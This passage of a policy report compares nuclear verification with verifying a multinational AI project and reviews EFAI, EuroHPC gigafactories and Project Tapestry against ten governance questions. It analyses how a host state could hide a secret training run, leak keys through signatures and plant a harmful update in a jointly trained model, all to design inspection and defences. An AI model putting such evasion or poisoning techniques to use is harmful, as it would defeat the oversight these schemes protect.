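Interviews can help check the log even when the people interviewed don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors can ask several engineers separately what their team did in March and compare the answers with the log. Even if a small group rehearses a story, its members have to agree on details such as shift patterns, broken machines and who was on holiday. The parties should agree on the permitted subjects beforehand, so that interviews don't become a way of stealing technical secrets.

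Rewards may encourage informants to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. The founders could also promise asylum in another member country, which might matter more than money to someone reporting their own government. They should pay only for claims that somebody else can confirm.

The chance that someone reports a secret run depends on how many people know about it and how likely each of them is to report it. If 40 people knew and each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With ten people and a 2 per cent chance each, it would be 18 per cent. A government hiding a run would choose people with security clearances, tell each of them as little as possible, and perhaps convince them that the run was legal.

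AI is also reducing the number of people a run requires. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but whoever controls such a system could train it not to. A better option for a shared project is to put staff from other founding members in every control room. Ten American technicians might keep a secret for their government, but they would find it harder with a Dutch and a Korean colleague on each shift.

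### A host that uses 5 per cent of the chips

Suppose the Virginia data centre has 100,000 project chips, and the US government secretly uses 5,000 of them to train its own model for 90 days. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run uses about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-4. At $2 an hour, the chip time is worth about $22 million. Assume the host has got around the chips' licence checks, which should have prevented this.

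It needs to explain the missing chip time. It could claim that the declared run was slightly inefficient, that the 5,000 chips were idle spares, or that they did work that it has forged.

| Check | "The run was slow" | "The chips were spare" | Forged work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and witnesses | No | No | No |
| Counting the chips | No | No | No |
| Recomputing 59 declared segments | No | No | Yes, 95% |
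| Comparing chip time with declared work | Only if the error is under 5% | No | No |
| Power meter on each server | No | Yes | No |
| Current sensor on each chip | Untested | Probably | Untested |
| Gateway at the edge of the site | Only if the model leaves by cable | Only if the model leaves by cable | Only if the model leaves by cable |
| Taps between servers | Perhaps, once someone can interpret the data | Perhaps | Perhaps |
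| Surprise memory checks on 59 chips | Yes, 95% | Yes, 95% | Yes, 95% |
| Staff reports and interviews | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The 95 per cent figure for recomputation assumes that 5 per cent of the declared segments are false and that rerunning a false segment exposes it.

A sensible host hiding other work on the chips would claim that the declared run was slow. The declared training would have taken place, so every segment would pass the check. All the chips would be present and drawing as much power as busy chips should. The only discrepancy would be utilisation of 38 per cent instead of 40, which an engineer could easily explain.

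Surprise memory checks work best because they don't depend on the host's explanation. Each randomly chosen chip has a one-in-twenty chance of holding the secret model. Five checks a week, or 65 over the 13 weeks, would be enough to catch the host with a probability of 96 per cent. If the host instead used all the chips for 72 minutes a day, a check at a random moment would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching it.

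These odds fall sharply if the host gets a warning. If inspectors had to fly to Virginia and sign in at the gate, the host would have hours to clear the memory. The other founders therefore need staff living near the site, or sealed devices inside it that start a check when they receive a signal from abroad. The host could block the signal, but the founders would notice that no answer came back and could stop renewing the licences for the declared run.

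## What nuclear verification does and how much of it carries over

For more than fifty years, inspectors have entered other governments' nuclear plants to check for missing uranium and plutonium. Most of them work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna that reports to the United Nations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons. The Agency's checks on that promise are called safeguards.

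Seven of the nine founders already accept these checks on all their nuclear material. The United States and Britain are recognised nuclear powers, so they open only the plants they have offered for inspection. The host that the other founders would most want to inspect is one of these two, so it has less experience of being inspected than the other seven.

### From declaration to conclusion

A state begins by declaring all its nuclear material and handing over the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors walk through each plant with the drawings, because a pipe that isn't on them could carry material away.

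The plant then keeps accounts much as a bank does. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, so it should hold 110 at the end of the year. If the operator measures everything and finds 109.2, the 0.8-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for". There is nearly always some, since scales are imprecise and powder sticks to pipes, so the inspectors check whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain.

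In a large plant, small measurement errors can hide a lot of plutonium. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms a year, enough for about ten bombs. In 2003, Japan reported that an older, smaller plant at Tokai had come up 206 kilograms short over 25 years, and later explained most of the gap. In a large data centre, a small percentage of unexplained chip time could likewise hide a lot of computing.

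Inspectors check the operator's figures by measuring containers chosen at random. If a store has *N* containers and a thief would have to empty *d* of them to get enough for a bomb, the inspectors need to check about *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)), where *β* is the risk they accept of missing the theft. Suppose 200 cans hold 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four. To keep the risk to 10 per cent, the inspectors check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 cans. A thief might instead take a little from every can, so the inspectors also measure a few cans very precisely.

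Between visits, the Agency relies on seals and cameras. Its traditional seal is a metal cap with random scratches on the inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches, close the cap over a wire, and check the scratches against the photograph when they cut the seal off. If the seals are intact and the camera footage has no gaps, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The Agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, inspectors have to find and remeasure everything, and they may never learn what happened in the meantime.

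Every year the Agency draws a conclusion about each state. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 locations, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 95 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

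### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The inspectors' targets depend on how much material a bomb requires and how long it would take to make one. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official values, which allow for material wasted in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how soon the IAEA wants to detect that such an amount is missing.

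| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Low-enriched uranium has a longer deadline because a state would have to enrich it further before it could use it in a weapon.

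*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the reasoning behind these deadlines. The Agency assumes that the state has already built its secret workshops and tested every other part of the bomb, so detection should take about as long as converting the material. By that standard, a month is too long for plutonium metal, because the Agency estimates that a state could shape it into bomb parts in seven to ten days. The 8-kilogram figure is also high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

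### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had been visiting regularly. They had focused on the material Iraq declared and had little right to look anywhere else.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its fuel research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if the building is on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can identify particles of enriched uranium too small to see. The IAEA draws its stronger conclusion, that a state has no hidden material, only for states with a protocol in force.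 There were 138 such states in 2025.

The founders need a similar right to inspect sites outside the project, which have no sensors or resident Dutch and Korean technicians. Their treaty should let them visit any place where a member could secretly train a very large model.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

Inspecting a nuclear warhead is harder than inspecting a power station because the warhead's design is secret. The inspectors want to be sure that their detector works and that its data are genuine (authentication). The host wants to be sure that the detector is safe and won't reveal or transmit anything secret (certification). Each side would like to be the last to handle the detector. Inspectors who have checked it don't want the host to take it away overnight, but the host can't let a detector it hasn't examined near a warhead.

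Choosing at random eases this problem. Suppose the host supplies ten identical detectors, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors use it. If it has tampered with two, the inspectors will take at least one of them apart. They have to choose before the measurement, because the host won't let them take home a device that has been near a warhead.

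This helps only if dismantling a device reveals the tampering, and even a good laboratory may miss a small change to a modern chip. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a radiation detector around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II. It has only a few thousand transistors, and its makers in the 1970s had no reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. A 6502 can't repeat a segment of AI training, but the founders should still keep seals, meters and perhaps gateways as simple as possible, even if the chips these devices monitor are very complex.

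An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and displays only a yes or a no. It might record the gamma rays from a warhead, calculate whether they come from weapons-grade plutonium, and turn on a green or red light.

Britain and Norway tested the idea in exercises that began in 2008. In the first, they swapped their real positions, with Norway playing a nuclear power dismantling a weapon and Britain playing the inspectors. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. The two countries also designed an information barrier together, using fairly simple parts that both could examine. In a second exercise in 2010, they looked more closely at how to let inspectors into a secret site.

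The exercises showed that a host could give foreign inspectors useful access without revealing how to make a weapon, provided both sides planned it in detail. The inspectors could use seals, cameras and escorted visits to follow a container through dismantlement, but they could not prove that it had held a real weapon at the start. The two countries also did not find a fully satisfactory way for inspectors to authenticate equipment that the host had kept in its own building.

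Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed an information barrier in 2014 that doesn't need a trusted computer. The host preloads a set of neutron detectors with the counts that a genuine warhead would leave missing. Measuring a genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, so the result shows no image, while a fake produces uneven totals. The inspectors choose at random which set to use with which object, so the host can't prepare a special set for the fake. They still need one warhead known to be genuine for comparison, which was also a problem in the exercises.

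AI inspectors would have an easier start than nuclear inspectors because they could recognise an approved model by its hash, without needing a genuine one for comparison. The information barrier for AI would be the trusted cluster, which would repeat a segment of training and report only whether it matched. Authentication would again be the weak point, because the cluster would need thousands of modern chips, which are too complicated to check the way Kütt and Glaser could check a 6502 processor.

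### How the test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of more than 300 stations that detect radioactive particles and the waves that explosions send through rock, water and air. Many are in countries that might one day want to hide a test. The network has been running for years, even though the treaty isn't in force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, haven't done so.

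Each station's equipment signs the data close to the sensor, using a secret key in an enclosure that detects tampering. A centre in Vienna receives the data, checks the signatures, and makes both the raw data and its own analysis available to all member states. The centre lists events without accusing anyone of a test, so each government decides for itself whether a test took place. A small country can recheck the signals without relying on American intelligence. The founders should copy this arrangement for their log, since it would give the Netherlands and New Zealand the same evidence as the United States.

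The signatures protect the data without hiding them. During the Cold War, American engineers working on seismic stations for the Soviet Union realised that Moscow would insist on reading every message before it left the country, in case the station was also spying. So the station sends readable data with a signature attached. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, then showed that the signature itself can carry a secret message. Many kinds of signature include a random number chosen by the signer, who can instead choose a number that encodes a message. The same trick could matter in a data centre, because a 32-byte key can be leaked a few bytes at a time. One remedy is to let both sides contribute to the random number.

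A host can also stop sending data. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed at least five people and released radiation. Within days, four Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting. Observers noticed, but nobody could make the stations transmit. Some later resumed and began sending their backlog.

### From a suspicion to the Security Council

An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the operator about it, since most turn out to be clerical errors. If the answers don't satisfy the IAEA, its director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board can demand an explanation or a special inspection. It can also ask for a fuller study. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains an assessment the board requested, covering all the signs of undeclared material in Iran.

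The IAEA's statute requires its board to tell the Security Council if it finds that a state has broken its agreement. In practice the board decides when to report, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Council can then impose sanctions or other binding measures, but only with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Inspectors supply the evidence, but acting on it takes political decisions by both the board and the Council.

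Detection worked very well at the start of North Korea's case. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once and had less than 100 grams. Inspectors found from samples that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it declared. When the Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave three months' notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice with one day left.

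A deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactor for eight years. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced that it was leaving the treaty and needed to wait only the one day left in its notice period. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no formal action for more than three years. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the test-ban network detected the explosion. The IAEA leaflet *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's current priorities.

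The founders can at least prevent a state from suspending its notice of withdrawal just before it takes effect and later leaving after only the remaining days. Their treaty should require a state that suspends its notice to start the whole period again if it later decides to withdraw.

### Iran and its inspectors in late 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the suspension to safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. The IAEA (2025) replied that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement, and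 asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium.

The missing uranium amounts to many significant quantities. Before the attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that level, about 42 kilograms of uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but can't check.

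Some inspections did resume. In November 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the IAEA board that inspectors had been to many of the sites that the bombs hadn't hit (IAEA, 2025). Another war began in February 2026. Washington and Tehran reached an interim accord in June. Grossi said it gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that inspectors would first check whether their old seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

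The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after its finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out. The previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions. The Council suspended them under a 2015 deal, and they came back into force in 2025. An analyst at the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

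In October Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access, and in November the Agency suggested returning in "incremental steps". Neither had worked by the end of November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

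Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the state broadcaster. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the Agency couldn't demand to see bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The four Western governments behind the resolution accept that the fighting made inspections less safe, but they argue in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that Iran can arrange visits when it wants them.

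Blame is disputed, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that matter most for a year and a half. Earlier inspections allowed the Agency to say, to a tenth of a kilogram, how much uranium Iran had just before the attacks, but the Agency could not force Iran to let inspectors back in.

A shared AI project can do somewhat better because it can reverse the default. In the nuclear system, a state that refuses inspectors carries on as before unless the Security Council agrees to punish it. Under expiring licences, the refusing state's project chips stop working unless the other founders agree to renew their licences, so an ally of that state would need a majority to protect it rather than a single veto. The founders could make access a condition of renewal and count a visit refused for, say, 48 hours as a breach, since a training run takes three months and a delay of fifteen months would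 be far too long.

This threat works only on chips that enforce the licences. A host with plenty of other chips would lose its share of the project but keep those chips, much as North Korea went without the treaty's benefits.

Iran's case also raises a problem that better procedure can't fix, which is that the information that reassures inspectors can also help an attacker. A full inventory of a data centre, for example, lists its location, power supply and most valuable machines. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. It is probably manageable among nine allies. If China joined later, as Forethought hopes, both sides would have to assume that the inspectors' notes might reach a military planner.

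### Function by function

Microsoft's advice to compare functions instead of whole institutions works well here, because some parts of nuclear verification carry over to shared AI projects almost unchanged and others don't carry over at all.

| Nuclear method | Nearest method for AI | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material accountancy | Chip inventory | Declare, count and investigate gaps | The count shows where chips are, not what they computed |
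| Seals | Log heads | Anyone who tampers leaves evidence | A seal protects the material itself, a log head only the record |
| Cameras | Network taps | A record of what came and went | Too much data to keep or review in full |
| Information barriers | Secret commitments (salted hashes) | Something checkable without revealing the secret | A commitment gives no answer until its owner opens it |
| Signed station data | Signed, witnessed log entries | Every member gets the same evidence | Little, though a log covers many more kinds of event |
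| Swabs for particles | None | Nothing | A deleted model leaves no dust |

The AI method has an advantage in two rows. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers and don't leave residue in pipes. A founder can also check a log head from home in a second, whereas the IAEA has to send someone to look at its seals, which Iran won't allow.

Cameras work well in a nuclear plant because little happens there. A cask of used fuel weighs many tonnes, and operators may move one only a few times a month, so a picture every few minutes is enough. A stolen AI model, however, could pass through a network tap in eleven minutes, among much legitimate traffic.

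### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material accountancy depends on plutonium being in only one place at a time. If someone steals 8 kilograms from a store, an inventory can reveal the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory can detect that kind of theft.

Sampling fails for the same reason. The thief in the plutonium store has to empty four cans out of 200, so inspectors can find the theft by checking fewer than half. But a thief who wants a model may need to tamper with only one server out of 1,000. In that case *d* is one, and inspectors would have to check 900 servers for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. They would also have to arrive before the thief removed the evidence. They would not have a month's warning, because the "conversion time" of stolen weights is however long it takes to load them onto other chips. The project therefore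 has to rely on preventing the theft of weights.

Uranium particles also let nuclear inspectors detect activity they missed when it happened. Iran's troubles with the board started with traces of uranium that the Agency had been investigating since 2018. A wiped disk leaves no comparable traces. The closest substitutes would be electricity bills, delivery records and staff who remember the run, all of which are easier to explain away than a particle of enriched uranium.

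Secret training is closer to the nuclear case, because it takes a lot of hardware and a fair amount of time. We can even work out a significant quantity for it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, takes about 11.6 million chip-days if each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second. A host with 50,000 hidden chips would need about 231 days, so inspectors visiting twice a year would catch the run before it finished, if they could recognise it.

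That figure wouldn't stay valid for long. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium has stood for decades because the physics behind it doesn't change. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the same 50,000 chips could match today's 231-day run in 26 days after two years. The founders would have to revise the limit and the inspection timetable at least once a year, and if nine parliaments had to approve each revision, the treaty would always be out of date. The founders should let a technical committee set both the limit and the timetable.

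The other difficulty is that the same chip can help design a vaccine and train a forbidden model on the same day. Nuclear technology has this problem too, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel. But if a centrifuge plant enriches uranium beyond its declared level, an inspector can measure the uranium. A chip produces files of numbers, which look much alike whatever the chip was used for.

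Defenders of the comparison point to the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that AI's supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the specialised goods on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The paper also projects that the largest training runs will keep growing, possibly to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, so it would be harder to hide than a centrifuge hall.

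The paper also proposes a bargain like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states accept inspections partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. States would submit their AI rules to an international agency, and those without its certificate couldn't import advanced chips. This would give inspectors some of the leverage they lack in Iran, but it would work best on states that have to import their chips. The United States has the leading chip designer and considerable influence over the other suppliers, so the concentration of the chip supply helps the founders restrain outsiders much more than it helps the other eight founders restrain the United States.

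The argument also depends on the largest training runs being the dangerous ones. The paper concedes that its proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to train models across many small sites.

Harack and colleagues answer that objection by assuming a worst case in which training across scattered data centres loses almost no efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty still has to cover. Their five-year estimate for data centres allows for these conditions, though they expect detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain very hard to verify. They also argue that cryptography already checks digital activity all over the world, every time computers use the internet, in reply to those who think such activity is inherently harder to check than physical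 activity.

That reply is right about records and signatures, where AI inspectors start with better tools than the IAEA had. It is less convincing about what happened inside a chip, because the internet's checks mostly confirm who sent a message and whether anyone changed it, not what the sender's computer was doing.

Harack and colleagues also note that new methods for verifying missiles late in the Cold War made possible agreements that governments had not seriously considered before, including the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. If so, the founders shouldn't wait for a treaty before paying for gateways and trusted clusters. They could start with a mock inspection, as Britain and Norway did. The American team would play the inspectors at an ordinary data centre, and a harmless model would stand in for a secret one.

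## How far existing multinational AI projects meet these requirements

Several groups of states and institutions have begun pooling chips, data or money for AI. None set out to build the nine-founder project, and most have had less than a year to write their rules. But each will have to decide who may train a model, who gets the result and who can stop its use. Outsiders can read each group's documents to see how much it has decided.

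### Ten questions for an assessor

| Question | Where to look | A good answer for the nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who votes on major decisions, and with what weight? | Treaty or statutes | No member can pass one alone |
| 2. Who can start a training run or a deployment, and who can stop it? | Statutes, licences | Six founders to start, three to pause |
| 3. Who holds the key that decrypts the weights? | Key policy | Each founder keeps its share at home, and nobody has the whole key |
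| 4. Who owns the weights, and who may use them? | Licence terms | The project owns them, and releasing them takes a separate vote |
| 5. What makes the chips obey the vote? | Hardware contracts | Licences that expire unless the founders renew them |
| 6. Who writes the log, and who can read it? | Log policy | Devices write it, and every founder can read it |
| 7. Who countersigns the log? | List of witnesses | Seven of nine national witnesses, or ten of thirteen with outsiders |
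| 8. Who checks that the log is true? | Inspection plan | Staff from several founders, without warning |
| 9. Can members inspect one another's other data centres? | Treaty | Yes, within two days |
| 10. What happens when a member leaves? | Withdrawal clause | A year's notice, new key shares, wiped chips |

An answer counts as "published" if it appears in a public document, "absent" if the founders have left the question undecided, and "unknown" otherwise. "Unknown" is not evidence of what the founders intend, because the answer may be in an unpublished contract.

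A published answer can still be a bad one. IANA publishes its rules for the internet's root key, but in a disaster it can operate its sites without the usual number of key holders. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so it does not answer question 10.

Questions 3 and 10 are the hardest to answer late. If one organisation generates the key and the members split it afterwards, they can't be sure that no copy remains. And a member that has already decided to leave has little reason to agree to strict terms.

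### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment.

EFAI's legal form is quite close to that of a shared project. The seven states plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which lets several EU states run a joint digital project. According to Libnanews, the consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company that will run the laboratory. Urenco has a similar structure, in which governments oversee a company. But Urenco's three governments kept a veto over who receives the centrifuge design, and it is unknown whether EFAI's seven states will have a veto over who receives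 a model.

The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders and write the rules for allocating public resources. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee sit as individuals, so they don't represent any state.

Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, out of more than €1 billion for the first phase. Libnanews names the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits among them, while Super Express's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole sum to those two. The contributions include money, computing time and engineering help, and the communiqué doesn't specify how much cash the laboratory will get. If AMD supplies the chips, question 5 will matter more, because AMD, like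 NVIDIA, is subject to American law.

The communiqué does not answer question 4, as it sets no licences for the laboratory's results, models or parameters. The founders want open science but also hope that the research will lead to new companies, and a company may be reluctant to build its business on a model that its competitors can download.

The timetable is ambitious. The organisers expect operations to start in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the launch, but they still have to set up both the consortium and the company. According to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026), an earlier consortium for language technology became fully operational eleven months after the Commission established it, and two others, for models of cities and for blockchain services, took 21 and 17 months to get a director in place. EFAI's laboratory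 might therefore start work before its shareholder can supervise it.

### How much EFAI could train

The seven states are considering providing 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. If the chips were H100-class, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, a year's allocation would total about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly seven times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, but a seventh of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which Forethought's draft treaty would require approval.

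Nobody has announced the type of chip. With A100s, an older model, the total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. With newer chips that do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would be 3.6 × 10²⁶, still well below the compute threshold. A single run would probably use much less, because the laboratory will divide the hours among several projects.

EFAI could still become powerful enough to need strict controls. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years the H100 allotment could produce abilities that take 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. So the founders should write the rules for keys and release into the statutes now, even if they don't use them at first.

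### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, which runs them as a shared public network. Axner (2026) counted 30,324 AI chips in the network in January, of several NVIDIA and AMD models, with another 27,104 due soon. EFAI's 100 million hours would take up 38 per cent of the existing chips' capacity over a year of continuous use, or 20 per cent once the new chips are added. It would also be much larger than earlier grants. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open multilingual models, announced an allocation of just over 10 million hours on four of the machines.

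EuroHPC's public voting rules answer question 1. Its governing board chooses which sites to fund, but its votes are mostly about machines. Winning a vote on a new supercomputer doesn't give a state a say over the models that users train on it.

The host also keeps a good deal of control. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), member states can volunteer time on their largest AI sites to EuroHPC, but only time they haven't already promised to someone else. A state that promises computing time to a shared project should have to put the promise in a contract.

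That regulation also provides for AI "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train and run very large models. According to the regulation, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful existing sites have. A gigafactory's coordinator must be based in the EU and controlled by people or companies established there. This excludes foreign owners, but the chips can still come from abroad. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026).

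The gigafactories could exceed Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 100,000 of the newer chips would take about 116 days to reach it at 40 per cent utilisation. EuroHPC and the states plan to award contracts for up to seven sites in early 2027, and each site should start operating within 18 months of signing. Private investors are expected to provide at least €20 billion of the more than €30 billion total.

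These contracts are a good opportunity to answer questions 5 to 8. Each coordinator has to sign a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. The agreement could require the coordinator to install power meters on the servers, keep a witnessed log of large training runs and leave space for a gateway at the edge of the site. It could also commit the operator to buying chips with built-in guarantees once they exist. Adding all this after the buildings open would cost more, and the operators would have less reason to agree.

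### Project Tapestry

In Project Tapestry, by contrast, the participants share a model but keep their own data. The AI Alliance, a non-profit with more than 200 member organisations in 29 countries, launched the project at a workshop in Paris in May 2026. BharatGen, an Indian AI developer with government support, will co-lead work on training across many sites. Most participants so far are companies, universities and research bodies, so Tapestry isn't strictly a shared project between states.

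According to AI Alliance (2026), the consortium plans to develop a base model centrally. Participants will receive it, continue training it on their own data and send back improvements. Each participant will own its data and the models it derives from the base.

The announcement doesn't explain how the consortium will merge these improvements, but a common method is to average the changes to each weight. Suppose one weight in the base model is 11. Training in India raises it to 13, and training in Vietnam lowers it to 10. Without showing each other their data, the two participants send back changes of +2 and −1. These average to +0.5, so the new base weight is 11.5.

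This protects the data less than it seems to, because a change in the weights can reveal something about the examples that caused it. The participants could encrypt their changes and decrypt only the average, as Narasimhan did with medical records. But encryption would also hide a change designed to damage the model. If India's change were −200 instead of +2, anyone would notice the effect on the average, but a small change that made the model unreliable on one subject might go undetected.

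Each participant could record a hash of its change in a tamper-evident log before the merge and keep the change itself on file. If the base model later behaved strangely, the participants could open the filed changes, find the harmful one and rebuild the model from the last good version without it.

The AI Alliance's guiding principle, that "sovereignty cannot depend on trust alone", would also suit the nine founders, but so far it is mostly an intention. According to the June announcement, early contributors will help shape the governance. The announcement also reports progress in adapting models to Vietnamese culture but gives no test scores.

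| Question | EFAI | Tapestry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Votes | Unknown | Absent: contributors will help shape the governance |
| 2. Starting and stopping | Partly published: the laboratory divides the computing time | Partly published: participants train locally |
| 4. Ownership and use of weights | Absent: no licences set | Published: participants receive the base model and own what they derive from it |
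| 3 and 5–10. Keys, chips, log, countersignatures, checks, inspections, leaving | Unknown | Unknown |

The answers to eight of the ten questions are unknown for EFAI, and seven are unknown for Tapestry. Neither project is about to train a dangerous model, so these gaps are not yet alarming. For EFAI, question 4 should be answered first, because several of the other questions will matter much less if the founders decide to publish everything.

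### What open release does to the keys

Once a project publishes its weights, anyone can download them unencrypted, so it no longer matters who holds the key. Expiring licences stop working too, because people can run their copies on ordinary chips, remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and ignore an order to stop.

In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a European model with more than 400 billion parameters. The model will be openly available to businesses, researchers and public institutions, according to Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) explains that the purpose of training it on European supercomputers is to ensure that nobody can cut off access. Open release achieves that very well. The nine founders would have the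 opposite aim, because they want to be able to switch off their newest model.

Keys are still useful before the release, because they can stop one member from taking the model during training and testing or publishing it before the others have seen the test results. The vote to release is the last one that affects the weights, and nobody can reverse it, so it should require approval from more founders than an ordinary deployment does, perhaps eight of nine.

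After the release, users can compare the hash of their copy with the one in the log to check that nobody has altered the model. If the model later turns out to have a dangerous ability, the log will show which tests the project ran before the release and who approved it.

Publication would also make the training easier to check. With a secret model, inspectors need a guarded cluster to repeat parts of the run. If a project publishes its data and the copies of the model saved during training, along with the final weights, any university with enough chips can repeat a few segments. If the project had to keep some of the data private, it could still publish the saved copies, but outsiders could repeat only the segments that used public data.

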